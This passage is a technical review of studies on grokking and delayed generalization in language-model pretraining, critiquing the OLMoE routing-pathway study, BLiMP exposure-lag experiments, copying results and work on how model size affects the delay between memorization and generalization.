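Text can pass the memorization test even when the model has almost no chance of reciting it. Li and colleagues tried values of the threshold ε from 1.5 to 2.0 on the chemistry passages to check how much it mattered. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or about 0.14, for each correct token, so the chance of producing a particular 20-token sentence word for word is about 4 in a billion billion. A model that has memorized a passage gives nearly every correct token a probability close to 1, for a loss near zero.

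In the check, the changes observed inside the model after "memorization" were much the same at every threshold. This is a fair answer to the concern that the result depended on one arbitrary number. But even the strictest threshold, 1.5, corresponds to a probability of only 0.22 per token, so the check does not cover text that the model has memorized in the ordinary sense.

Choosing ε to admit a fixed share of passages makes the problem worse, because even a model that had memorized nothing would have a "memorized" group. That group would be the quarter or so of passages that were easiest to predict and whose loss had settled.

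Much of this text was also new to the model. By step 5,000, OLMoE had read at most 0.6% of its dataset (5,000 / 1,100,000 × 1.3). If the sampled passages were spread evenly through training, more than 99% of those counted as memorized at step 5,000 were passages the model had not yet read. By the same calculation, it had read at most 15% of the dataset by step 125,000 and at most 44% by step 370,000. The passages in the earliest group were probably very formulaic, since the loss on them at step 5,000 was already within 0.05 of its final value.

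Li and colleagues acknowledge that the model's loss on a passage can settle before the model has read it. They attribute this to the model combining what it has learned from other text, and they concede that earlier work might have called it generalization. Generalization is the more accurate name, so for these passages the reported delay is between two kinds of generalization, predicting unfamiliar text and answering questions.

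The commonsense passages may not have been in the training data. They come from a collection of books, but according to *OLMoE Open Mixture of Experts Language Models*, the training mix consisted of web pages, code, scientific papers, math text and Wikipedia.

A stable loss doesn't mean that learning has stopped, either. Suppose that 2% of the tokens in a math passage are the results of calculations, and that the model's loss on them falls from 3 to 1. The typical probability it gives these results rises from 5% to 37%, which could make a large difference to its answers. But the average loss on the passage falls by only 0.04, so the passage still counts as stable.

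The biggest difference from grokking is that OLMoE keeps getting more text during the delay. In modular addition, the training set is fixed, so a late improvement has to come from the network reorganizing what it already has. OLMoE trains on roughly half a trillion further tokens between one checkpoint and the next, so it could learn to solve a math problem from that text, without any delayed effect from earlier passages. The model was also still learning from its training text in general. At least three-quarters of the sampled passages did not pass the memorization test before the last checkpoint, meaning their loss was above the threshold or still changing.

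### How much of the delay comes from the selection?

The curves for the matched groups look like textbook grokking, with a flat loss and a much later jump in accuracy. Li and colleagues selected the passages for their flat loss and the questions for their jump in accuracy, and any group chosen this way will show both.

The effect can produce a sharp jump even when the answers are random. If the model answered 10,000 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin at each of the ten checkpoints, about 1 question in 64, or 156 in all, would be wrong at step 490,000 and right at all five later checkpoints. As a group, these questions would jump from 0% to 100% accuracy at step 615,000, although the model had learned nothing. OLMoE did get better at math, but the sharpness of its jump is not evidence that the model changed suddenly.

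The average delay is also close to what random matching would produce. The four groups of passages in the table became stable at step 186,000 on average. If there was a group of questions for each of the first nine checkpoints, those groups became stable at step 491,000 on average. Matching passages to questions at random would therefore give an average delay of about 305,000 steps, compared with 335,000 in the table. Li and colleagues say they concentrated on text that became stable early because it left more checkpoints to study afterwards, but this choice also leaves more room for long delays.

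If they instead matched all nine groups of passages with all nine groups of questions, the delays would add up to zero, because both sides contain the same nine steps. In the five pairs that the paper doesn't show, the model would then have answered the questions reliably an average of about 268,000 steps before the loss on the matching text settled.

The order of the pairs is harder to explain by chance, because random matching would put the four groups of questions in the same order as the passages only 1 time in 24. So the similarity measure probably picks up something real, but that could just be difficulty. Simple math pages may resemble simple math problems, and a model learns both sooner.

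### Following text through the experts

Li and colleagues also looked for changes inside OLMoE during the delay. Some of these changes are easy to observe because OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its 16 layers contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them, so only about 1.3 billion of the model's 6.9 billion parameters are active for any one token. The router scores every expert based on the token's hidden state, then turns the scores into routing weights that add up to 1.

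A passage's pathway is the sequence of experts it uses, layer by layer. Li and colleagues expected a memorizing model to handle each passage in its own way and a generalizing model to send related passages along similar pathways.

To record a pathway, they averaged the routing weights over all the tokens in a passage and ranked the experts in each layer. They kept the top experts until their combined weight passed 0.7, then joined the lists from all 16 layers. The distance between two pathways is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. For example, if one passage uses experts 3, 1 and 5 in some layer and another uses 3, 5 and 2, deleting the 1 and adding a 2 at the end makes the lists match, so the distance is 2.

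At the start of pretraining, nearly all passages took the same pathway and the distance between pathways was low. The distance rose as the pathways diverged, then fell among the passages that had passed the memorization test, even though the loss on them no longer changed. Most of this fall came from the early layers, while the distance rose in the last layer. The changes were small, with the average over all domains staying between about 525 and 555 edits.

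One possible explanation is that routing changed everywhere for reasons unrelated to generalization. For example, OLMoE's training includes a term that encourages the router to use all the experts evenly, which could have shifted every pathway at once. Li and colleagues tested this in two ways. They measured the distance between math passages and code passages, and found that it rose and fell without a trend. They also compared the distance with routing entropy, which is high when a passage spreads its weight evenly over many experts. Across 141,530 pairs of passages, entropy explained only about 6% of the variation in distance. Separately, they got the same pattern with cutoffs from 0.5 to 0.8 in place of 0.7. These results make it likely that related passages really did come to share more of their routes.

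But shared routes don't necessarily mean the model has generalized. The distance was also low at the start, when the model could do very little, so a low value could come from a model that has learned little or one that has learned a lot.

### A consistency measure with a puzzling sign

The second measure, pathway consistency, concerns a single passage and how smoothly its routing continues from layer to layer. Each expert has its own row of numbers in the router's weight matrix. For each layer ℓ, Li and colleagues average these rows, weighted by how much the passage uses each expert, to get a vector e_ℓ. They then compare neighboring layers by cosine similarity and define

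C = 1 − (1/(L − 1)) · Σ cos(e_ℓ, e_ℓ₊₁) / m

where *L* is the number of layers, the sum runs over the *L* − 1 pairs of neighboring layers, and *m* is the largest of the cosines (plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero).

A model with four layers has three pairs of adjacent layers. If the cosines for those pairs are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, *C* is 0. If they are 0.8, 0.4 and 0, *C* is 0.5. A higher *C* therefore means less consistent routing, as Li and colleagues say. Yet they report that consistency rises with benchmark accuracy, with correlations above 0.9. If they correlated *C* itself with accuracy, the model improved as its routing became less consistent, which is the opposite of their conclusion.

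The simplest explanation is that Li and colleagues reversed the sign before computing the correlations. But the consistency and distance labels in their plot of the correlations may also be swapped. That plot shows consistency values of 680 to 690 and distances of about 0.3, while the paper's other plots show consistency at about 0.3 and distances in the hundreds. They may have rescaled the distances, but nothing in the formula explains the high consistency values. If the labels are swapped, the signs agree with the formula, but accuracy then rises with pathway distance, which would contradict the main finding. It isn't clear from the published paper which explanation is right.

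Another weakness of the formula is that it divides every cosine by the largest one, so a passage whose cosines are all 0.1 gets the same score as one whose cosines are all 0.9. The formula measures only how evenly similarity is spread over the layers.

### Correlations from about five checkpoints

Li and colleagues propose the two pathway measures as a cheap way to monitor generalization during pretraining, without fine-tuning or benchmarks. They support this with the correlation between each measure and benchmark accuracy, across checkpoints. A correlation of 1 or −1 means that the points lie exactly on a straight line, and 0 means no linear relationship:

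| Measure | Math | Code | Commonsense | Chemistry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pathway distance | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.98 | −0.93 |
| Pathway consistency | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Training loss | −0.04 | −0.07 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Training loss, moving average | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Validation loss | 0.48 | 0.55 | −0.58 | −0.33 |

Loss should fall as accuracy rises, so a useful loss measure would correlate strongly and negatively with accuracy. None of the three loss measures does so in all four domains, and the pathway measures track accuracy far better.

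These correlations rest on very few points. There were ten checkpoints, and Li and colleagues used only those after accuracy in a domain had begun its sustained rise. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* reports that the fitted lines use five. With so few points, almost any quantity that drifts in one direction late in training will correlate strongly with accuracy. If accuracy at five evenly spaced checkpoints were 40%, 45%, 55%, 60% and 62%, its correlation with the step number would be 0.98, as high as most of those for the pathway measures. The step number requires no computation, but Li and colleagues don't include it in their comparison.

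Leaving out the early checkpoints also makes pathway distance less useful as a monitor. Distance first rises and then falls during pretraining, so a developer has to know that the model has passed the early phase before treating a low distance as a good sign. Li and colleagues used benchmark accuracy to identify when that phase ended, but pathway distance is supposed to replace benchmark accuracy.

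Fine-tuning also complicates the accuracy figures, because a checkpoint's score depends on both what it learned in pretraining and how much it gains from fine-tuning. For math, the fine-tuning consisted of training on other math problems. To address this, Li and colleagues doubled the rank of the LoRA adapter, which sets how many weights the adapter adds, from 32 to 64. In the commonsense domain, the correlation for distance went from −0.98 to −0.99 and the one for consistency from 0.98 to 0.96. The size of the adapter therefore makes little difference, but both versions used the same fine-tuning data, and the check did not include a model without fine-tuning.

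### A theorem about fixed routes

Li and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the error of a one-layer mixture-of-experts model, in order to explain why simpler pathways should help. The proof uses a table H, called a kernel, with an entry for each pair of training inputs. An entry is large when the two inputs use the same experts and those experts treat them alike. Part of the limit grows with the effective dimension of H,

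d = Σ μᵢ / (μᵢ + λ)

where the μᵢ are the eigenvalues of H, roughly the strengths of the independent patterns in the table, and λ sets the strength of a penalty on changes to the weights. With λ = 1, a hundred patterns of strength 1 give an effective dimension of 50. If all the strength goes into a single pattern of strength 100, the effective dimension is just 0.99. Li and colleagues argue that shared pathways concentrate the kernel in this way and so reduce the error.

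However, the theorem assumes that the router is fixed and that the experts stay close to their starting weights, as in lazy training, where the features hardly change. The theorem can compare two models with different fixed routers, but it doesn't cover a model whose routes change during training, as Li and colleagues claim to have found in OLMoE.

A smaller effective dimension also does not always lower the limit on the error, because another part of the limit grows when the kernel lacks the patterns needed to produce the right answers. Simpler routing therefore helps only if the kernel keeps those patterns. In the example above, if the answers depend on patterns whose strength has fallen from 1 to 0, this other part of the limit becomes four times as large.

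To connect pathway distance with the theorem, Li and colleagues trained small one-layer models with 16 experts on artificial data. They gave each model a different random router and kept it fixed. Models with a larger average pathway distance had a larger effective dimension. This supports one step in the argument, but the comparison doesn't test whether either quantity is related to error on new data.

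### A second model and later versions

Li and colleagues posted the paper in June 2025 and revised it in July and October. In the preprint, they list their reliance on a single model as a limitation and explain that no other large mixture-of-experts model had a full set of public checkpoints. The version published at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations adds a second model, nanoMoE, which they trained themselves.

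NanoMoE has 55 million parameters and was trained on about 25 billion tokens of web text over 50,000 steps. Li and colleagues again saved ten checkpoints. They had another language model go through 10,000 training passages and pick out the 7,857 that involve commonsense reasoning. They tested nanoMoE on four commonsense benchmarks without fine-tuning, which answers the objection about LoRA better than changing the adapter's rank does. Pathway distance fell and consistency rose after the loss leveled off, and their correlations with accuracy had absolute values between about 0.8 and 1.

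This is useful support for the claim about routing, but it has weaknesses. The paper plots distances for two groups of passages. One group became stable at step 45,000, with only one checkpoint after that, so its downward trend is based on only two points. On one benchmark, the correlation between distance and accuracy is −1.0000, which is very unlikely for real measurements at more than two checkpoints. The paper also gives no accuracy scores for nanoMoE, so readers can't tell how much the model improved on these benchmarks.

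The NanoMoE results don't replicate the delay itself, because Li and colleagues did not match the model's training passages with benchmark questions or report how long any improvement lagged behind the loss. So the evidence for a delay in pretraining still comes from OLMoE alone, and the step counts come only from its math results.

The preprint and the conference paper also word the claim differently. The preprint's conclusion claims the first empirical evidence of grokking in large-scale language model pretraining. The conference paper's conclusion describes the main result without the word "grokking", saying that generalization can come well after memorization, but its abstract still says that grokking occurs.

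### Strict and loose definitions

Li and colleagues do not show grokking in OLMoE by the strict definition, which requires near-perfect training accuracy before the late improvement. A loss of 1.5 to 2 is far too high for near-perfect accuracy. The model also predicts passages it was not trained on as well as it ever will, so it is already generalizing on its training task.

The study reports delayed generalization in the looser sense, because the loss on some passages settled hundreds of thousands of steps before the model could reliably answer questions on similar topics. This delay is a good reason not to judge a model's abilities by its loss alone, but it is weak evidence that learning the passages led to the later answers, since the passages and questions are connected only by their similarity.

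Researchers could test that connection directly by training two copies of a model on the same text, but leaving a chosen group of passages out of one copy's training data. If those passages have a delayed effect, the two copies should score about the same on the related questions at first, and the copy trained on the passages should score higher only long after its loss on them has leveled off.

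## Do smaller pretraining runs show a delay when exposure is tracked?

Small language models show a delay. They learn to answer grammar questions somewhat earlier when the key phrase appears in their training text than when it doesn't. The gap is usually a few hundred steps, at a stage when the models are still improving quickly at everything. Differences in word frequency may explain much of the gap.

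The main evidence comes from Muckatira and colleagues, who wanted to compare seen and unseen examples, which the OLMoE study did not do. They divided the questions of one benchmark according to what the model had been trained on, rather than comparing training text with benchmark questions.

### Sorting grammar questions by exposure

The models had 35, 60 and 130 million parameters and were trained on C4, a large collection of cleaned-up web pages. Each run lasted 2,000 steps, or about 200 million tokens, with a checkpoint every 100 steps. The models were tested on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 datasets of sentence pairs. Each pair has a grammatical sentence and a nearly identical ungrammatical one, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so random guessing scores about 50%.

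For each sentence, Muckatira and colleagues extracted a critical phrase, which contains the word that differs and the context needed to judge it. Here the phrases are "this sketch" and "this sketches". A pair counts as exposed if either phrase appears word for word in the text of the 2,000 steps, and as unexposed otherwise. The lag is the number of steps from the first checkpoint where accuracy on the exposed pairs reaches 80% to the first where accuracy on the unexposed pairs does.

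The main results come from three runs of the 60-million-parameter model with different random seeds:

| Grammar test | Example | Exposed pairs | Unexposed pairs | Lag in each run, in steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Determiner–noun agreement 1 | this sketch / this sketches | 873 | 127 | 500, 200, 100 |
| Subject–verb agreement 1 | Paula references / Paula reference | 383 | 617 | 500, 300, 400 |
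| Subject–verb agreement 2 | students perform / student perform | 476 | 524 | 300, 900, none measured |
| Irregular past participles | the mushroom went / the mushroom gone | 234 | 766 | 500, 600, 500 |
| "There" with raising | there is soon to / there is willing to | 254 | 681 | 500, 400, 400 |
| Determiner–noun agreement 2 | this book / these book | 883 | 117 | 0, 0, 0 |

In one run, the unexposed pairs of subject–verb agreement 2 never reached 80%, so that run has no lag.

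Two groups of questions might reach 80% at different times by chance, especially if one group is small. To check this, the researchers randomly split each dataset 1,000 times, keeping the group sizes the same, and measured the lag each time. In the first five datasets, the real lag was statistically significant (p < 0.05) in 13 of the 14 runs with a lag. In most of those 13, at most one of the 1,000 random splits had a lag as large as the real one, so group size can't explain the results.

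The exposed pairs also generally led the unexposed pairs in the 35- and 130-million-parameter models. On most datasets, the unexposed pairs reached 80% sooner in the smaller model than in the larger one, but the larger model trained at half the learning rate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

### How the datasets were chosen

Muckatira and colleagues looked for datasets in which they could measure a transition. They excluded 19 of the 67 datasets because the model already did well in the first 300 steps, and 27 because it never reached 80%. Six of the rest met their other requirements, which were a critical phrase shorter than the sentence, at least 100 exposed pairs, and unexposed pairs that reached 80% before training ended.

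None of these filters requires the exposed pairs to improve first, so they don't create the lag. But the researchers then dropped determiner–noun agreement 2 from their main analysis because it had no lag. They disclose this, and the result is best summarized as a lag in five of the six datasets they could test. The filters may also have removed some of the longest delays. For example, the researchers excluded two datasets of irregular subject–verb agreement because accuracy on the unexposed pairs peaked at about 75%.

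### Familiar phrases or common words?

A phrase made of common words is more likely to appear in 200 million tokens than one made of rare words. The exposed pairs may therefore be easier because the model has had more training on their words, whether or not it has memorized the phrases. The random splits don't test this, because each one puts a mix of common and rare words in both groups.

The timing of exposure also makes memorized phrases a doubtful explanation. A pair counts as exposed even if the model reads the phrase only near the end of the run. In the irregular participle dataset, the exposed pairs reached 80% at around step 500, when the model had read a quarter of its text. A phrase that occurs once in the run had only a 1 in 4 chance of appearing by then.

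Reading the phrase may not even help, since the ungrammatical phrase counts too. "Student perform" appears in correct sentences, such as those containing "help the student perform", as well as in the ungrammatical "The student perform". For this example, the paper lists the phrases as "student perform" and "student performs", although the grammatical sentence is "The students perform". If the researchers searched for the phrases as listed, they missed the correct one, "students perform".

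One set of figures is more direct evidence for the role of word frequency. On determiner–noun agreement 1, the paper reports accuracies of 21%, 17% and 28% at steps 100, 200 and 300, then 70% at step 500. These figures are probably for the unexposed pairs, because accuracy on the whole dataset averaged 57% over the first three checkpoints. Guessing would score 50%, so at first the model usually preferred the wrong noun.

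A likely reason is that the model gave the more common form of the noun a higher probability, regardless of the determiner. If "plaza" is much more common than "plazas", such a model will give "these plaza" a higher probability than "these plazas". When the correct form is rare, the correct phrase is also less likely to occur in the training text, so pairs like this will tend to be in the unexposed group.

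That would explain why the sixth dataset has no lag. It tests the same rule with nearly the same division of pairs, but both sentences in each pair contain the same noun and only the determiner changes, so the noun's frequency can't favor the wrong sentence. If the lag came from memorizing phrases before learning the agreement rule, it should appear in both datasets.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) also supports this explanation. It analyzes more than 1,400 checkpoints from models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Early in training, the models' predictions matched the overall frequency of each word most closely. Later they matched the frequencies of two-word sequences, then of longer ones. The order was the same in transformers and in two other types of network.

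Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) had already divided test sentences by exposure in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*. They trained BERT, a model that fills in missing words, on Wikipedia and tested whether it chose the right verb form. On natural sentences, its error rate was 3.3% when the subject and verb had appeared together in training and 8.8% when they had not. On nonsense sentences, which offer fewer other clues, the two error rates were closer, at 15.6% and 17.6%.

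The relative frequency of the two verb forms mattered much more. On the nonsense sentences, BERT's error rate was 2.2% when the right form was at least 16 times as common as the wrong one, and 62.5% when the wrong form was at least 16 times as common. Wei and colleagues then changed the frequencies in the training text and confirmed that they affect the model's predictions. They also found that BERT's errors on rare verbs came mostly from not having learned whether a form was singular or plural, rather than from failing to apply the rule. A lag could arise in the same way if a model learned the rule before it learned which rare words are plural.

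The effect of word frequency largely fades with enough training. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) rebuilt all 67 BLiMP datasets with common, rare and very rare words. Seven fully trained models scored only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points lower on the very rare versions than on the common ones, and their scores on grammatical agreement held up especially well. But a typical word in the very rare group occurs only about 14 times in 200 million words, so small models could still struggle with such words early in training.

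An experimenter could separate the two explanations by matching the groups for word frequency, or by comparing phrases that have already appeared in training with phrases that will appear only later in the run. Muckatira and colleagues recorded when each phrase first appeared, so they may already have the data for that comparison.

### Changes inside the models

Muckatira and colleagues also looked for internal changes between step 100 and the checkpoint at which the unexposed pairs reached 80%. They call this interval the delayed generalization window, although it starts at step 100 for every dataset, regardless of when the exposed pairs improved.

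The first measure is code length, the number of bits needed to encode a phrase using the model's predictions:

L = −Σ log₂ p(token | earlier tokens in the phrase)

If the model gives the two tokens of a phrase probabilities of 1/8 and 1/4, the phrase has a code length of 3 + 2 = 5 bits. For the grammatical phrases of unexposed pairs, most of the drop in code length occurred within the window. The researchers take this, together with the rise in accuracy, as a sign that the model was learning the grammatical pattern.

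But nearly all text became easier to predict at that time. The training loss fell from 7.59 at step 100 to 4.91 at step 600 and 4.00 at step 2,000, so three-quarters of the fall came by step 600. The margin, which is the log probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one, is a more specific measure. For determiner–noun agreement 1, it rose from 0.57 at step 600 to 3.12 at step 2,000, so the model's preference for the grammatical form kept growing long after most of the fall in loss.

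The second measure uses concept vectors. For each exposed pair, the researchers subtracted the model's hidden state for the ungrammatical sentence from its hidden state for the grammatical one. They averaged the differences and tested whether the resulting direction separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in the unexposed pairs. Separation improved over training for determiner–noun agreement 1, subject–verb agreement 1 and "there" with raising. Irregular participles were separable from early on, while separation for subject–verb agreement 2 stayed close to chance, even though accuracy on it rose.

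The vectors also spread over more independent directions after the transition. This is hard to interpret, because one might expect a single general rule to produce a more uniform contrast. In Fan and colleagues' deeper digit networks, a related measure fell as test accuracy rose.

Finally, they measured attention from the word that differs to the word that determines its correct form. At step 100, one attention head attended from "sketch" mostly to "Raymond", the first word of the sentence. After the transition, it attended mostly to the determiner, "this". Its average attention to the determiner rose by 0.81, on a scale from 0 to 1, while that of another head in the same layer fell by 0.65. In the other four datasets, the largest increases ranged from 0.35 to 0.63 and were mostly in different heads.

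Among 64 heads, some will show large changes whatever the cause. The researchers did not disable the heads to see whether accuracy fell, so these results don't show that the model relied on those heads.

### A short lag during rapid learning

The lag differs from grokking in length and setting. On irregular participles, unexposed pairs took about twice as many steps as exposed ones to reach 80%, while the factor in the two-hop experiment was about 50.

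The models also never came close to fitting their training text. A loss of 4.00 corresponds to a typical probability of about 2% for each correct token. During a lag of 500 steps, a model processed about 50 million more tokens, including many new examples of the same grammatical rules. Weight decay also had little time to act. The paper doesn't report the weight decay strength, but even a value of 0.1 would need about 10,000 steps to shrink the weights substantially.

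Muckatira and colleagues call their result an analogue of grokking and contrast the lag they find between checkpoints with the prolonged gap seen over many passes through the data. They also say that a pair counts as unexposed if the model has not read its exact phrase, even if the model has met the same grammar elsewhere. The split can therefore show whether a model does better on phrases that occur in its training text, but not when it first meets a rule.

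They object to the OLMoE study's reliance on training loss. They also point out that Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, which makes it unclear whether the late improvement came from pretraining alone. They avoid both problems by testing the raw checkpoints and comparing two groups of questions of the same kind.

### Copying random text

*Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports a late improvement much further into pretraining. The researchers trained a 162-million-parameter model on 40 billion tokens of text and tested whether it could copy from its prompt. Each prompt contained 50 sequences of random tokens, averaging 18 tokens in length, followed by a repeat of the first 12 tokens of one sequence. The model had to produce the next six tokens of that sequence. Because the tokens were random, the model could not have learned the answer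 in training.

The training loss levelled off after about 5 billion tokens. Copying accuracy stayed low until 10 billion tokens and rose sharply at around 15 billion. These results are averages over three random seeds.

The scoring may have made the surge look sharper than the change in the model, because an answer counts only if the model copies all six tokens of the ending. If it copied each token correctly 50% of the time, independently, it would get all six right less than 2% of the time. At 90% per token, it would get all six right 53% of the time.

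When Lv and colleagues halved or doubled the batch size, the copying ability still appeared after about 38,000 steps, although the models had read very different amounts of text. They liken this to the finding that the amount of data doesn't affect the speed of grokking. But in the two-hop experiment, the gap stayed constant when measured in passes through the data, not in steps. The copying result shows only that the skill takes a certain number of weight updates to develop.

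Lv and colleagues also tracked induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. These formed first in shallow layers and later in deeper ones, which they compare with the upper-layer circuits that appear in the two-hop task. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* finds that frequent, reliable repetition of neighboring token pairs in the training text is enough to produce induction heads. The timing may therefore depend on how much repetition the text contains, without the model first having to overcome a stage of memorization.

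Regularization helped, as it often does in grokking. With 10% of attention connections randomly switched off, the surge came after 10 billion tokens instead of 15 billion. Weight decay of 0.1 raised the final accuracy, but Lv and colleagues don't report that it made the surge come earlier.

The late rise in copying does not fit the strict definition of grokking, because a flat training loss does not establish near-perfect training accuracy, and strings of random tokens are very different from the text the model learned to predict. Lv and colleagues concede that training loss doesn't show the saturation seen in traditional grokking tasks, since a model can finish learning one skill while improvement on other skills keeps lowering the loss.

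The evidence that copying on ordinary text had stopped improving is a score that tracks how well the model uses earlier context. The score levelled off after about 4,000 steps, or 1.85 billion tokens, long before the surge. This makes the result similar to structural grokking, in which a model succeeds early on familiar material and late on an unfamiliar kind. But the score also reflects how well the model uses earlier text to infer a passage's topic and style, so a stable score doesn't prove that the model already copied as well as it could.

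### Does recall come before rule use?

Several other studies of checkpoints find that some form of recall develops early, but the definition of recall varies among them. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) studied Pythia, a family of openly released models with public checkpoints. Much of the models' word-for-word memorization developed before step 20,000, during or before the rise of basic grammatical ability on the BLiMP benchmark. This rules out the possibility that memorization begins only after a model has learned grammar, but it does not show whether one replaces the other.

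*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) compares Pythia's predictions with those of a lookup model. The lookup model finds the longest recent string of tokens that also occurs in the training text, then predicts whatever usually followed it. The match between the two models' predictions peaked partway through pretraining, then levelled off or declined slightly. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose mainly after the peak, and the paper describes this rise as grokking.

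In the early stage, the models were imitating short phrases, since the matching string was four tokens or shorter in 72% of cases. It isn't clear that they were using rules in the later stage, because trivia questions mostly test recall of facts. On SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the models improved during both stages.

The point in training at which a model appears to learn facts can depend on the test. *The Future of Facts* (2026) finds that the abilities to recall and to recognize a fact emerge at different points, in the same order across model families and sizes. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that how often a fact appears in the training text strongly predicts whether OLMo models can recall it, and that this relationship appears early in pretraining. Both the gap between recall and recognition and the effect of frequency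 can occur without a switch from stored answers to a rule.

The early lag disappears in an experiment with artificial sentences that removes the link between exposure and word frequency. In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) built a language of 60 words in six categories of ten. Each sentence contains one word from each category, five in a fixed order and the sixth at either end. Within a category, every word is equally likely. The researchers trained small transformers on half of the 100,000 possible five-word combinations and tested them on held-out combinations.

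A model that has learned nothing needs 6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits to encode a sentence. One that has learned the grammar perfectly, but not which sentences were in training, needs 1 + 6 × log₂ 10 = 20.93 bits. If a model encodes its training sentences in fewer bits than that, it must have memorized something about them.

In all three models, the code lengths for training and held-out sentences first fell together towards 20.93 bits. The smallest model stayed near that level for a million steps. The two larger models later went below it on training sentences and got worse on held-out ones, the largest model most of all. These two models learned the rule before they memorized the training sentences, which is the reverse of the order in grokking.

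This doesn't show that models always learn in that order. The grammar was simple, and the training set covered half of the possible combinations. Arithmetic networks also generalize without a delay when they see half or slightly more of the table. The researchers used no weight decay, so nothing in the training rule directly penalized the growth of a memorized solution.

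## Do larger models wait longer before they generalize?

Larger models do not consistently take longer to generalize. On modular division, larger transformers generalize in fewer epochs than small ones, but they memorize the training data even faster, so there is a delay between memorization and generalization that small models often don't have. On a much smaller addition task with a fixed learning rate, a model with 50 million parameters took about three times as many epochs to generalize as one with 12,000.

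### Why spare capacity matters

A model that is too small to store its training answers has to find some regularity in them to lower its loss. An overparameterized model can fit the data just as well by memorizing the answers. It learns a rule only if the rule is quicker to learn than the memorized answers, or if training favors the rule once both are available, according to the circuit efficiency explanation.

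Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, saw both situations in modular addition with 3,000 training examples. A transformer with a width of 8 (the number of values in each hidden state) could memorize only some of the examples. In some runs, its training and validation accuracy later rose together while its parameter norm grew. A transformer with a width of 64 memorized all the examples first and generalized later, as its norm fell. The small model could reduce its training loss by learning the rule, so the loss alone was enough to favor generalization, while the larger model's loss was already close to zero after memorization.

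Larger models also needed less data in these experiments. The 64-wide model generalized almost perfectly from 3,000 examples, while a 32-wide model needed 4,000. But Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, found that larger transformers needed more film reviews to reach 80% accuracy. They had induced grokking by making the starting weights ten times larger, as in *Omnigrok*, and kept that factor and the weight decay the same for every model size. The trend may therefore be due more to that setup than to model size. Both studies tested accuracy after limited training, so neither measured which circuit was more efficient.

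### How much can a parameter store?

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured capacity and speed separately. To find a model's capacity, they trained it on random labels, which it can only memorize, and computed

M = Σ [log₂ V + log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

where V is the number of possible labels and p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability the model gives to the correct one. With 115 possible labels, a blind guess leaves log₂ 115 = 6.85 bits unknown. A model that gives the correct label a probability of 1/2 has stored 5.85 of those bits, and one that is certain of it has stored them all.

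As the researchers enlarged the random dataset, the amount of information each model stored reached a maximum. This maximum grew by about 0.785 bits per parameter, well below the 2 bits found in earlier work on language models. The figure comes from one training setup, which used a weight decay of 1 and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. The models had about 5,600 to 20,700 parameters, although Song and Ye apply the figure to models with up to 32 million.

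For division modulo 113, half of the table contains 6,328 training examples. Storing that many random labels takes about 43,300 bits, so by this measure a model needs roughly 55,000 parameters to hold them.

### Enough room to memorize, but no delay

In the main experiment, Song and Ye used ten primes from 97 to 139 and trained two-layer transformers of many widths, with ten random seeds for each. They define memorization time as the number of epochs a model needs to reach 99% training accuracy on a randomly labeled dataset the same size as the division training set. Generalization time is the number of epochs it needs to reach 99% accuracy on held-out division questions.

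The smallest models underfitted, with low accuracy on both training and held-out questions. Somewhat larger models generalized immediately, with no lag between training and held-out accuracy. The largest fitted their training data before they generalized, which Song and Ye count as grokking. Many of the models that generalized immediately had more than enough capacity to memorize the training set, so that capacity alone doesn't produce a delay.

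The explanation lies in how slowly a nearly full model memorizes. Let f be the share of a model's capacity that the data would fill. Over the range they could measure, Song and Ye fitted

memorization time ≈ 12.07 · e^(11.11 f) epochs

A model with 110,000 parameters has twice the capacity needed to memorize division modulo 113, so f = 0.5 and the formula gives a memorization time of about 3,100 epochs. With 1.1 million parameters, f = 0.05 and memorization time drops to 21 epochs. Generalization time also falls with size, but more gradually over this range, so memorizing the table becomes faster than learning the rule.

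Circuit efficiency does not explain why the general rule is slower to learn. In these transformers, whether it is slower at all depends on the model's spare capacity.

The model size at which the two times cross predicted well the size at which the delay began. Across the ten primes, the rank correlation between the two sizes was 0.988, though the delay began with about 32% fewer parameters than the crossing. The random-label data used random inputs as well as random labels, so the test did not measure how long a model takes to memorize the division table itself. For modular addition and multiplication, the crossing did not detectably improve on predictions based on the prime and the operation.

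Many of the delays were also very short. A model size counts as consistently grokking if all ten seeds show any positive delay, even one epoch, and several qualifying sizes had minimum delays of one to five epochs. The scoring makes delays look shorter, because Song and Ye measured training accuracy with dropout on and validation accuracy with dropout off. On random labels, scoring the training data with dropout off made memorization appear 2 to 14 times faster. Some models that seemed to generalize immediately may therefore have fitted their training data slightly before generalizing.

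### Can a dataset be too large for grokking?

To extrapolate, Song and Ye fitted a second pair of formulas, with P for the number of parameters and p for the prime:

generalization time ≈ 8.02 × 10⁸ · p^(−0.45) · P^(−1.11)

memorization time ≈ 2.94 · e^(15.5 f)

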